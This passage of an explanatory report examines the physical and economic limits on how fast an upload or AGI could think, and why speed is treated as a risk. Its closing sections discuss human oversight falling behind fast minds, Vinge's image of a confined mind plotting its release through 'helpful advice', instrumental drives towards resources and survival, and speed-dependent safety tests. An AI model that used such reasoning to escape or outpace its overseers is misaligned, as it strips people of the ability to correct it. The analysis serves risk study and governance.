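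In 2025, Forethought, the research group that published Eth and Davidson's report, described two hardware feedback loops. In the first, AI improves chip technology, so each new chip does more. In the second, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building more chip factories and more of the equipment and power plants those factories need. Forethought expected the first loop to take months and the second to take years. Months seems right for a new chip design on an existing manufacturing process, but a better lithography machine or a new process would usually take years.

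Only the first loop can make a single mind faster. The second would mainly allow more minds, though they could also work on better chips. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which AI automates both software and hardware research. In that model, fast enough automation could in principle produce an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The combined feedback can therefore be stronger than either loop alone.

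### Memory chips and power

AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in volume. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that customers had already taken its entire memory production for 2026. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary computer memory, so switching production to it reduces the supply of ordinary memory. New factories take years to start production. Micron, another of the three, broke ground on a plant in Idaho in 2022 and in late 2025 expected to finish the first wafers in mid-2027.

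A memory shortage would affect uploads especially badly if most of their chips store the state of their synapses, as the 2026 forum estimate suggests. A designer could have a much faster processor ready but still have to wait for enough memory to use with it.

Electricity supply takes even longer to expand. The International Energy Agency said in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. These delays matter less for one mind than for many. At 700 watts per H100, the forum post's 10,000 to 40,000 chips per upload would draw 7 to 28 megawatts, which a large data center can already supply. Running 5,000 such uploads at the middle of that range would take about 90 gigawatts, and even the fastest designers would have to wait for people or robots to build the power plants.

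## Physical limits on the speed of a mind

A fast designer could in time build more factories and power plants, but three limits would remain. Signals take time to cross a machine, every operation uses energy, and the machine has to get rid of the resulting heat.

### How far a signal can travel

A signal may take 10 milliseconds to get from one region of a brain to another. In an upload at s = 1,000,000, the same signal has only 10 nanoseconds to arrive, and light covers 3 metres in that time. In general,

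greatest distance = speed of light × delay in the brain / s

A faster mind must therefore run on a smaller machine or tolerate signal delays that are longer relative to its thinking. The program can wait for late signals, which slows the mind down but doesn't change it. If it continues without them, its timing will differ from the original brain's, and it may no longer behave like the same person.

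Simulations that exchange spikes at every step leave less time for signals to travel. With simulated steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a speedup of s = 1,000, each step lasts 100 nanoseconds of real time, in which light travels 30 metres. At a millionfold speedup, light would travel 3 centimetres per step.

Signals on circuit boards travel at only about half the speed of light. At that speed, the width of the machine sets these limits:

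| Width of machine | Time to cross | Top speed if signals have 10 ms of brain time | Top speed if signals have 0.1 ms of brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm, about the size of a brain | 1 nanosecond | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 3 m | 20 nanoseconds | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 m | 0.67 microseconds | 15,000 | 150 |
| 1 km | 6.7 microseconds | 1,500 | 15 |

Engineers could get closer to the higher figures by placing closely connected neurons side by side. Only signals between distant regions would then have to cross the whole machine, and those have the longest delays in a real brain too.

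Larger animals also have longer signal delays. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a summary of research on reflexes, nerve signals travel at about 42 metres per second in a shrew and 70 in an elephant. The elephant's leg is 100 times as long, so a signal takes about 50 times as long to travel along it.

Today's equipment adds far more delay than the speed of light does. If an upload had to send a network message that took half a microsecond for each 0.1-millisecond step, it couldn't run faster than s = 200, even if computing took no time. Delays inside a chip also limit speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, points out that Nvidia's A100 needs about 30 clock ticks for each access to its nearest cache, a small, fast memory. At roughly a billion ticks per second, one access per step would limit the upload to about s = 3,300.

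An AGI that doesn't copy a brain has no such deadlines, but signal travel time still limits how fast it can complete serial steps. If a language model needed 320 successive exchanges between chips per token, and each signal travelled 3 metres at the speed of light, it could write at most about 300,000 tokens a second.

### Power rises with speed

If each operation takes the same amount of energy at any speed, a mind that runs twice as fast uses twice as much power. A mind that needs 1 kilowatt at human speed needs 1 megawatt at s = 1,000 and 1 gigawatt, the output of a large power station, at s = 1,000,000.

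| Power at human speed | Power at s = 1,000 | Power at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts (a living brain) | 20 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| 1 kilowatt | 1 megawatt | 1 gigawatt |
| 14 megawatts (20,000 H100 chips) | 14 gigawatts | 14 terawatts |

The last row uses the 2026 forum post's estimate of the chips an upload would need. Its final figure is about four times the world's average electricity production.

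The energy used per subjective year doesn't change with speed. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 1-kilowatt mind's electricity costs about $880 per subjective year. At s = 1,000,000 the bill is $100,000 an hour, but the mind does 114 subjective years of thinking in that hour. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt of power to one place.

Assuming constant energy per operation is also optimistic, because chips usually need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. If both go up by 10%, the formula for switching power gives a 33% increase. Adding processors instead avoids the higher voltage but makes the machine bigger, so signals take longer to cross it.

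### The least energy a computation can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Nobody can now tell from the cell which value it held. The laws of physics don't let that information simply disappear, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The least energy needed to erase one bit is

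E = k × T × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, the figure in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of computing by whole civilizations. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which applies the same physics to language models, estimates that modern logic gates use 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the limit each time they switch.

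Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit without saving energy overall. At 150 kelvin the minimum is half what it is at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out to the room-temperature surroundings.

A reversible computer, unlike mainstream processors, keeps enough information to run every step backwards. It therefore has nothing to erase and could get below the limit. It still loses some energy to friction or electrical resistance, but less per operation when it runs more slowly.

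### How much more efficient chips can become

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present kind of chip can still improve. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up the two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

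"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" assumes that reliable switching takes roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. It also assumes that an operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, based on the simplest multiplier circuits and the overheads of real chips. Drawing random values from the plausible range for each quantity gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or about 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations. Nvidia's H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings.

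The estimate is very uncertain. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold, or about five to ten doublings. The estimate also excludes reversible and analogue designs.

Newer work gives a similar figure for transistors. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one of the best current transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch (one attojoule is 10^−18 joules). It puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 0.4 attojoules, which leaves room for a 75- to 125-fold improvement, or six to seven doublings. A whole chip would gain that much only if its wires, which account for up to half of its energy use, improved equally.

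Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that better digital switches alone can deliver the largest savings, because one digital multiplication takes thousands of switching events. They suggest analogue circuits that multiply with a few movements of charge instead. Moving an upload to such circuits would mean rebuilding it, as with the BrainScaleS machine.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that efficiency gains are flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) per operation. The H100's peak figures imply about 700 femtojoules, so less than three doublings of efficiency would remain. But the paper doesn't specify the length of the numbers for this floor, which matters because Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Their limit for 16-bit operations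 is about 3.4 femtojoules, which seems the better guide because they show how they calculated it.

Other publications repeat that estimate without confirming it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as the maximum for hardware efficiency but warns that other bottlenecks could come first.

Chips' energy efficiency has been improving by 40% a year. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years from the H100's release in 2022. If the trend has held since then, chips have already achieved about two of the 7.7 doublings needed for that gain.

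The Landauer limit is much further away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, assumes that an 8-bit operation has to erase about ten bits. The limit would then be 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the note's figure for current chips, or between 21 and 22 doublings. The need for reliable switching would remove about seven of these doublings, since the practical minimum energy per switch in Mamaluy's paper is about 140 times the Landauer limit. Programs that tolerate errors could regain some of them, and an upload might be one such program, because real neurons are noisy.

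The brain may already be about as efficient as CMOS chips can ever become. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain does 30 to 3,000 times as much computing per joule as current AI hardware. A 207-fold improvement in that hardware would fall near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many chip operations are equivalent to a second of brain activity.

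### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. An H100 chip gives off up to 700 watts from 814 square millimetres of silicon. That is 86 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate gives off over the same area.

Cooling gets harder in a fast mind because signal delay forces the machine to be compact. At s = 1,000,000, the 1-kilowatt mind gives off 1 gigawatt inside a cube 3 metres wide. If all the heat had to leave through the cube's surface, each square centimetre would have to pass about 1,850 watts. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford removed 790 watts per square centimetre from a small piece of silicon by pumping water through microscopic channels.

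The coolant must therefore flow through the inside. If the chips produce as much heat per unit area as the H100, the machine needs about 1,160 square metres of them, which could be arranged as 130 sheets, each 3 metres square and about 2.3 centimetres apart. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes hypothetical cities of emulations in which branching cooling pipes fill about half the volume, carrying in icy slurry and carrying out nearly boiling water. With the same arrangement, the cube would need about 2.4 tonnes of water per second, flowing at around one metre per second, which would take remarkable plumbing but is physically possible.

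The next doubling would be far harder. At s = 2,000,000 the mind gives off twice as much heat and has to fit into a cube half as wide, with an eighth of the volume. Each cubic metre then produces 16 times as much heat, the sheets are only 1.5 millimetres apart, and the water has to flow eight times as fast. Because heat per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of speed, halving the energy per operation would allow only 19% more speed near this limit.

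### Hanson on the cost of speed

Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which the cost of running a mind still rises in proportion to its speed. *Scales*, a chapter of his book, gives two reasons to estimate it at a million times human speed or more. First, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them one million to 300 million times as fast. Second, a neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could compute a neuron's response in 10,000 switching times, it would run about a million times faster than the brain.

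The first argument holds for a machine the size of a brain, but not for one that fills a building. The result of the second depends on whether speed is measured in switching events or clock ticks. Each tick of a processor's clock includes many successive switching events, and an H100 ticks only 1.83 billion times a second. A program that needs 10,000 ticks per response would run about 3,700 times faster than a brain. Hanson also says the million-fold speedup depends on cheap energy and cooling.

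His later work relies on reversible hardware to keep energy costs down. A simple model shows how this could make cost proportional to speed. Suppose *N* reversible processors share the work of a mind at speed *s*. Each runs at a rate proportional to s/N and loses energy per operation in the same proportion, so

cost = a × N + b × s²/N

Here *a* is the rent for one processor and *b* reflects the price of energy and cooling. The cheapest choice of *N* makes the two terms equal, giving a total of 2s√(ab), which is proportional to speed. This fits Hanson's expectation that emulations will spend about as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. But *N* also rises with speed, so a faster mind needs a larger machine, while signal delay requires a smaller one. Cost can therefore stay proportional to speed only until the machine is too large for signals to cross it in time.

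### Why emulations might run at many speeds

When the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, owners can choose the speed that suits the job. In *The Age of Em*, the typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Managers and programmers run faster because one fast mind can coordinate more tasks. Retired emulations run slowly because it costs less. Speeds cluster at levels about a factor of eight apart.

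Distance matters more to faster minds because the same signal delay seems longer to them. Hanson calculates that emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that far and back, which seems to them like a tenth of a second, about a human reaction time. At a million times human speed, they would have to be within 15 metres. Keith Henson, an engineer, notes in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that light needs 2/15 of a second to go round the Earth, which would seem like about a day and a half to a mind running a million times faster than a human. *Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes Henson's worry that a mind spread over many computers would think more slowly because its parts would be out of date with each other.

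Signal delay is no obstacle to Hanson's typical speed. At s = 1,000, a signal that takes 10 milliseconds in the brain must arrive in 10 microseconds, in which light travels 3 kilometres. Energy is a bigger problem. By the forum post's estimate, one such mind would need 14 gigawatts with H100s. The full 207-fold improvement in chips would reduce this to about 68 megawatts, still far too much for each of billions of ordinary workers. Hanson's society therefore needs either hardware much more efficient than CMOS or uploads that require much less computing.

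Hanson also links a mind's speed to the size of its body. *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992) describes a six-foot person shrunk to 6.8 millimetres and made of similar materials. The natural period of a movement, such as the swing of an arm, shrinks with the body, so its movements are about 266 times faster. A mind would have to think about that much faster to control the small body as easily as a person controls a full-sized one. By the same rule, a mind at s = 1,000 would need a body only a millimetre or two tall.

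Heat is a problem here too. In the 1992 formulas, heat rises with the square of processor speed, so the mind produces 56 watts at its full 640 times human speed and about 10 watts when slowed to match the body. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, gives 16 watts for a similar body and jokes that it would "glow like Tinkerbell". A human shape 7 millimetres tall has about 0.28 square centimetres of skin, so if it could lose heat only by radiation, it would reach roughly 1,500°C, which is hot enough to glow. Hanson suggests that such uploads could live underwater, or that larger, slower ones could use reversible computers.

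Even the 16-watt figure depends on nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. They would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 instructions per joule, more than 50 times the CMOS limit for 16-bit operations.

### Which limit comes first

Whether power or message delay limits a single mind's speed depends mainly on how much power the mind needs at human speed. Suppose its owner can supply 1 gigawatt, and each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time requires one message that takes half a microsecond. The message delay limits the mind to 200 times human speed, regardless of how much power it uses. If the mind needs more than 5 megawatts at human speed, the power supply limits it to a lower speed.

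An upload that needs 14 megawatts would reach only about 70 times human speed (s = 70), or six doublings. A larger power supply would help, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months. But adding chips to raise the speed would spread the machine over a larger site, so its messages would take longer. A 1-kilowatt mind would reach the message limit before the power limit, after between seven and eight doublings.

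More efficient chips would make communication, rather than power, the first limit on speed. With the full 207-fold improvement, the 14-megawatt upload would need 68 kilowatts at human speed, and a gigawatt would be enough power for nearly s = 15,000. But the upload could not exceed s = 200 unless engineers also made communication faster. Present technology therefore allows roughly six to eight doublings above human speed for an upload that exchanges signals at every step, and somewhat more if it can run several steps between messages.

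Physics allows many more doublings. A 1-kilowatt mind could in principle reach about s = 1,000,000, or 20 doublings, in a machine a few metres across, if signals between its distant parts can take 10 milliseconds of brain time. Beyond that speed, the first obstacle is probably heat from the compact machine. A more efficient mind could run somewhat faster, and a brain-sized machine with reversible hardware could run faster still. Hutter also notes that today's computers are very far from the physical limits.

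These limits are distant for a mind that waits for others to improve its hardware. If that hardware improved by 27% a year, as graphics chips did on the brain simulation, eight doublings would take about 23 years. In the simplest model of a speed explosion, a mind would complete them in just under four years, and would then need a different kind of machine to keep accelerating.

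## What speed alone is worth, and why it is counted as a risk

Present technology might take a mind six to eight doublings above human speed, or from s = 64 to s = 256. If nothing else about the mind changes, the value of that speed depends on how much the mind has to think about and how well it thinks.

### Speeding up the mind, its surroundings or both

Hutter describes a mind as an agent that acts on an environment and receives observations from it. A faster computer can speed up the agent, the environment or both.

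Suppose a town of uploads lives in a virtual world on one computer, and the operators double the computer's speed. Everything in the town, including the inhabitants' thinking, runs twice as fast, so they notice nothing. They could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, where people would seem slower, though no less intelligent. If the computer went through a speed explosion, the town would live through an endless future in a finite amount of calendar time, and the inhabitants would see the outside world gradually come to a halt.

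Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter's example is a worker with very slow colleagues. If they speed up, the worker gets more information before each decision, which helps as long as the worker has time to take it in.

Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation but fewer observations per subjective hour. Suppose an upload of a doctor gets a patient's blood test results every six hours. At s = 100, it has 25 subjective days to think about each result, but it also has to wait that long for the next one. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what a mind can do with little information. The doctor may well notice something on the first day that it would have missed in an hour, but the twentieth day probably adds very little.

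The value of speed also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to work out, so a faster player is no better. Perfect chess exists in theory, but no computer could calculate it, so extra time keeps helping. When the old Stockfish engine ran with eight times as much computing power, it gained 189 Elo points, or 63 per doubling. At that rate, an engine running 100 times faster would gain about 420 points and score about 92% against its slower self. The real figure is probably lower, because each doubling tends to add less the more time an engine already has per move. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, but on complicated learning problems they level off below the best possible answer.

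### A faster dog and a faster person

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, doubted that speed could make up for missing abilities. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster than a person "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from ours in more than speed, and he thought it the better guide to what a world with superhuman minds would be like.

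The example is convincing for dogs but less so for people. An upload of a scientist, unlike a dog, can write down what it learns one year and build on it the next. Humans went from the first farms to computer chips in roughly 10,000 years without much change to their brains. But billions of people took part, and they could run experiments and correct each other's mistakes, so one person thinking alone for 10,000 subjective years might achieve far less. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of subjective years at a million times human speed.

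The same doubt applies to AGIs. In the IEET essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel point out that a system clever enough to do general housework might still be unable to work in an AI laboratory. Until some AGI can do that research, they argue, progress will depend on how deeply and fast humans think. Running the housework system 100 times faster wouldn't change this.

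In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, an upload could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom thinks speed helps most with tasks that have many steps that must happen in order. Large groups of minds do better at work they can divide up, or that needs many different skills. He also expects a fast mind to prefer digital work, because physical objects would seem to move extremely slowly.

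Bostrom argues that the difference between a fast mind and a cleverer one may not last, because a fast mind, given enough time, could develop the technology to build a cleverer one. This assumes that human-level researchers could find out how to do it, and that they wouldn't need many slow experiments.

### The argument that speed is dangerous

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) review how AGIs might cause a catastrophe, which they define as global harm with ten million or more deaths. AGIs could gain power gradually, as people hand over more and more decisions to them, or suddenly, through a hardware overhang, a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion. In the overhang Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, a conceptual breakthrough lets AGIs run on far less hardware, so existing computers can suddenly run many more of them, or run them much faster.

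A speed explosion is the only kind that has to wait for new chips, so people would have more chances to interrupt it, at least while they still run the chip factories.

Speed doesn't give a mind harmful goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a powerful AGI could be dangerous without any hostility towards people, because extra resources and its own survival would help it achieve almost any goal. If an AGI is harmless, running it faster gives its owner more harmless work. Speed is a risk mainly because it leaves people less time to notice and correct a mind that isn't harmless. The argument for worrying about hardware upgrades in particular has three premises:

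1. People find it harder to supervise a system that gets more subjective time between their decisions.
2. Safety tests at one speed may not predict how a system will behave at another.
3. Somebody with better hardware can gain a lead without any visible change in software.

### More thinking between human decisions

Suppose a company takes a week to review a proposal from a mind at s = 100 and leaves the mind running. By the end of the review, the mind has done 700 days (about 1.9 years) of thinking. The table shows how much subjective time passes during other human delays.

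| Human delay | At s = 10 | At s = 100 | At s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute reply | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| One-hour meeting | 10 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| One-week review | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| Three-month investigation | 2.5 years | 25 years | 250 years |

Vinge used an extreme version of this to argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to the outside, by captors who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoners would be 32 seconds for the captors. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of some "helpful advice" that also happened to free them.

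Checking everything one fast mind produces would take many people. A mind at s = 100 does 16,800 subjective hours of thinking in a calendar week. If people could check its work in a tenth of the subjective time it took to do, the owner would need 42 full-time reviewers. Hutter expects that outsiders could at first record a fast society and study it in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind. He expects that their recording equipment would later become inadequate, and they could monitor only rough statistics.

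The world outside the computer doesn't speed up, which limits what a faster mind can do. During a one-week review, the mind may have two years to think, but only one week of deliveries, experiments and court hearings. A dangerous plan that requires a new factory would still have to wait for the factory to be built. This limit offers much less protection when the mind can act through computers, since it could copy files, break into networks or send messages within seconds.

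Operators can also pause the program while they review it, so the mind gets no extra time to plan. But at s = 100, the owner loses nearly two years of the mind's work during a week's pause, and a competitor who doesn't stop to check will get ahead.

Another reply is that people can use fast tools too. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices before people could react. A simple automatic rule then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, acting faster than any human could have, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

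Vinge wanted more research on combining people with computers, which he thought was probably an easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone. Hutter thinks this can work only for a while, because the biological brain has a fixed capacity and the artificial part would eventually do most of the thinking. A monitoring program could be simpler than the mind it watches, as the trading rule was, and people could test it more thoroughly. But judging whether a long and subtle plan is safe may require a monitor about as capable as the planner, and then somebody has to supervise the monitor too.

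### Testing at one speed and working at another

Suppose testers give a system eight hours to break into a computer network. The task takes the system 40 subjective hours, so it fails at s = 1. The same system would succeed on a machine five times faster. Reporting only that it failed an eight-hour test would give a false sense of security.

Testers can easily avoid this mistake by setting the limit in subjective hours or, for a language model, in tokens. According to Hutter's analysis, a system in a virtual environment should behave the same if testers change the speed of both together, so they can test it at whatever speed is convenient. But real people don't speed up, so once the system works with them, it gets more thinking time per observation than it had in the test. To reproduce this, testers would also have to slow down the simulated people relative to the system.

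Long periods of use are another problem. A month-long test at s = 1 gives a system one month in which to go wrong, but a month of work at s = 100 gives it more than eight subjective years. In that time, an upload might become bored or lonely, or change its mind about its employer. Testers could use the faster machine to simulate eight years in a month, but they would still have to read and understand the results at human speed.

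Operators can also raise the speed in small steps and check the system after each one. This is harder with a new, more capable model, whose abilities may all appear at once. Ord worries that larger jumps between AI models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones cause. Jumping straight from s = 1 to s = 100 would remove the same chance, but operators could choose not to make that jump.

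### A lead from better hardware

If two companies run the same system, one at s = 1 and the other at s = 10, the faster system will have done nine more subjective years of thinking after one calendar year. Someone who compared only the two programs would find no difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, writes up to 14 times faster on Cerebras wafers with the same weights.

Ord similarly argues that if AI systems help to build their successors, faster progress would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making the leader more likely to win everything. At s = 10, a rival three calendar months behind is two and a half subjective years behind.

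The lead may be smaller in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol finished whole office tasks only 5.6 times faster on the wafers, because part of each task didn't speed up. Hardware is also hard to hide and slow to obtain. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, new factories take years to build, and a large data center needs a lot of land and electricity. A mind that needs 14 megawatts at human speed would need 1.4 gigawatts at s = 100, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

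A mind that needs only 1 kilowatt at human speed would be much easier to hide. At s = 100 it would use 100 kilowatts, about as much as one rack of current AI chips. Its owner might not have to buy the hardware, since companies already rent out fast hardware. So although the chip supply as a whole is fairly visible, outsiders usually can't tell who is running which system, or how fast.

### Proposed responses

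Sotala and Yampolskiy think the most promising responses in the medium term are:

- regulation
- merging people with machines
- confining AGIs
- building AGIs that only answer questions
- giving AGIs weaknesses in their motivation that people could use to control them

For the long term, they prefer teaching AGIs human values and designing them to think more like people. None of these proposals is specific to speed. Speed probably weakens confinement most, if Vinge's prisoner is a fair comparison.

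Ord suggests that governments require leading AI laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training a model. He considers these times central because feedback can't run away to infinity unless generation times fall towards zero. He also lists stronger restrictions, such as enforced pauses at certain levels of capability, a limit on how much capability can increase per month, and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

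Ord is mainly concerned with AI research, where a company can keep a new generation to itself for months. Chipmakers usually announce their new products, so the public already knows roughly how long a hardware generation takes. The public would learn more if companies also reported how much of the chip design AI had done and how fast they run their own most capable systems.

Some proposals would limit hardware. In *Time* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he wrote that data centers in countries that broke such limits should be "destroyed by air strike". A milder proposal, the Chip Security Act, which US senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require exported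 AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

Limits on training would do little to control speed, because a company can move a trained model to faster machines. Keeping track of chips would help more, because it would show who has enough of them to run a mind fast.

Current rules don't measure serial speed either. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling a version of its A100 with slower connections. A year later, US officials dropped the connection test and relied on measures of computing performance. That closed the loophole, but slow connections are one of the main limits on the speed of a single mind spread over many chips. A rule meant to limit the speed of minds would probably need to cover connections and memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

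Both Vinge and Hutter doubted that limits would last. Vinge thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Hutter expected it to be harder to stop people developing faster computers than to stop AGI research, though he didn't think either was impossible. Both wrote before advanced chipmaking came to depend on a single supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. That dependence gives governments more control than they had then.

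### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers cover rapid progress in general and don't separate faster hardware from better software. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked some of them to judge an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave a 41 to 60% chance that the argument was broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

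The answers were more cautious when the question set a time limit. Respondents imagined that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty years. Both a speed explosion and rapid improvements in software would count as explosive progress, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think a speed explosion is.

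Grace and colleagues did ask one question about hardware. They listed five things that drive AI progress, including researchers' effort and better algorithms, and asked how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each. Respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most. But developers mostly used cheaper computing to train larger models, so their answer isn't evidence about the value of running an unchanged model faster.

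AI researchers aren't necessarily good forecasters, and small changes in a question's wording can change their answers a lot. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Only 15% of the people invited took part, although Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the peer-reviewed version of the paper that most groups responded at similar rates.

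The next survey in the series went out in December 2024, but its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures from the survey's 1,580 respondents. They put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%.

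Two smaller surveys asked more directly about AI that speeds up its own development. The AI evaluator METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten successful forecasters how much AI progress might accelerate in several hypothetical situations. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. When asked whether such a system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% said this was very plausible and another 33% said it was somewhat plausible.
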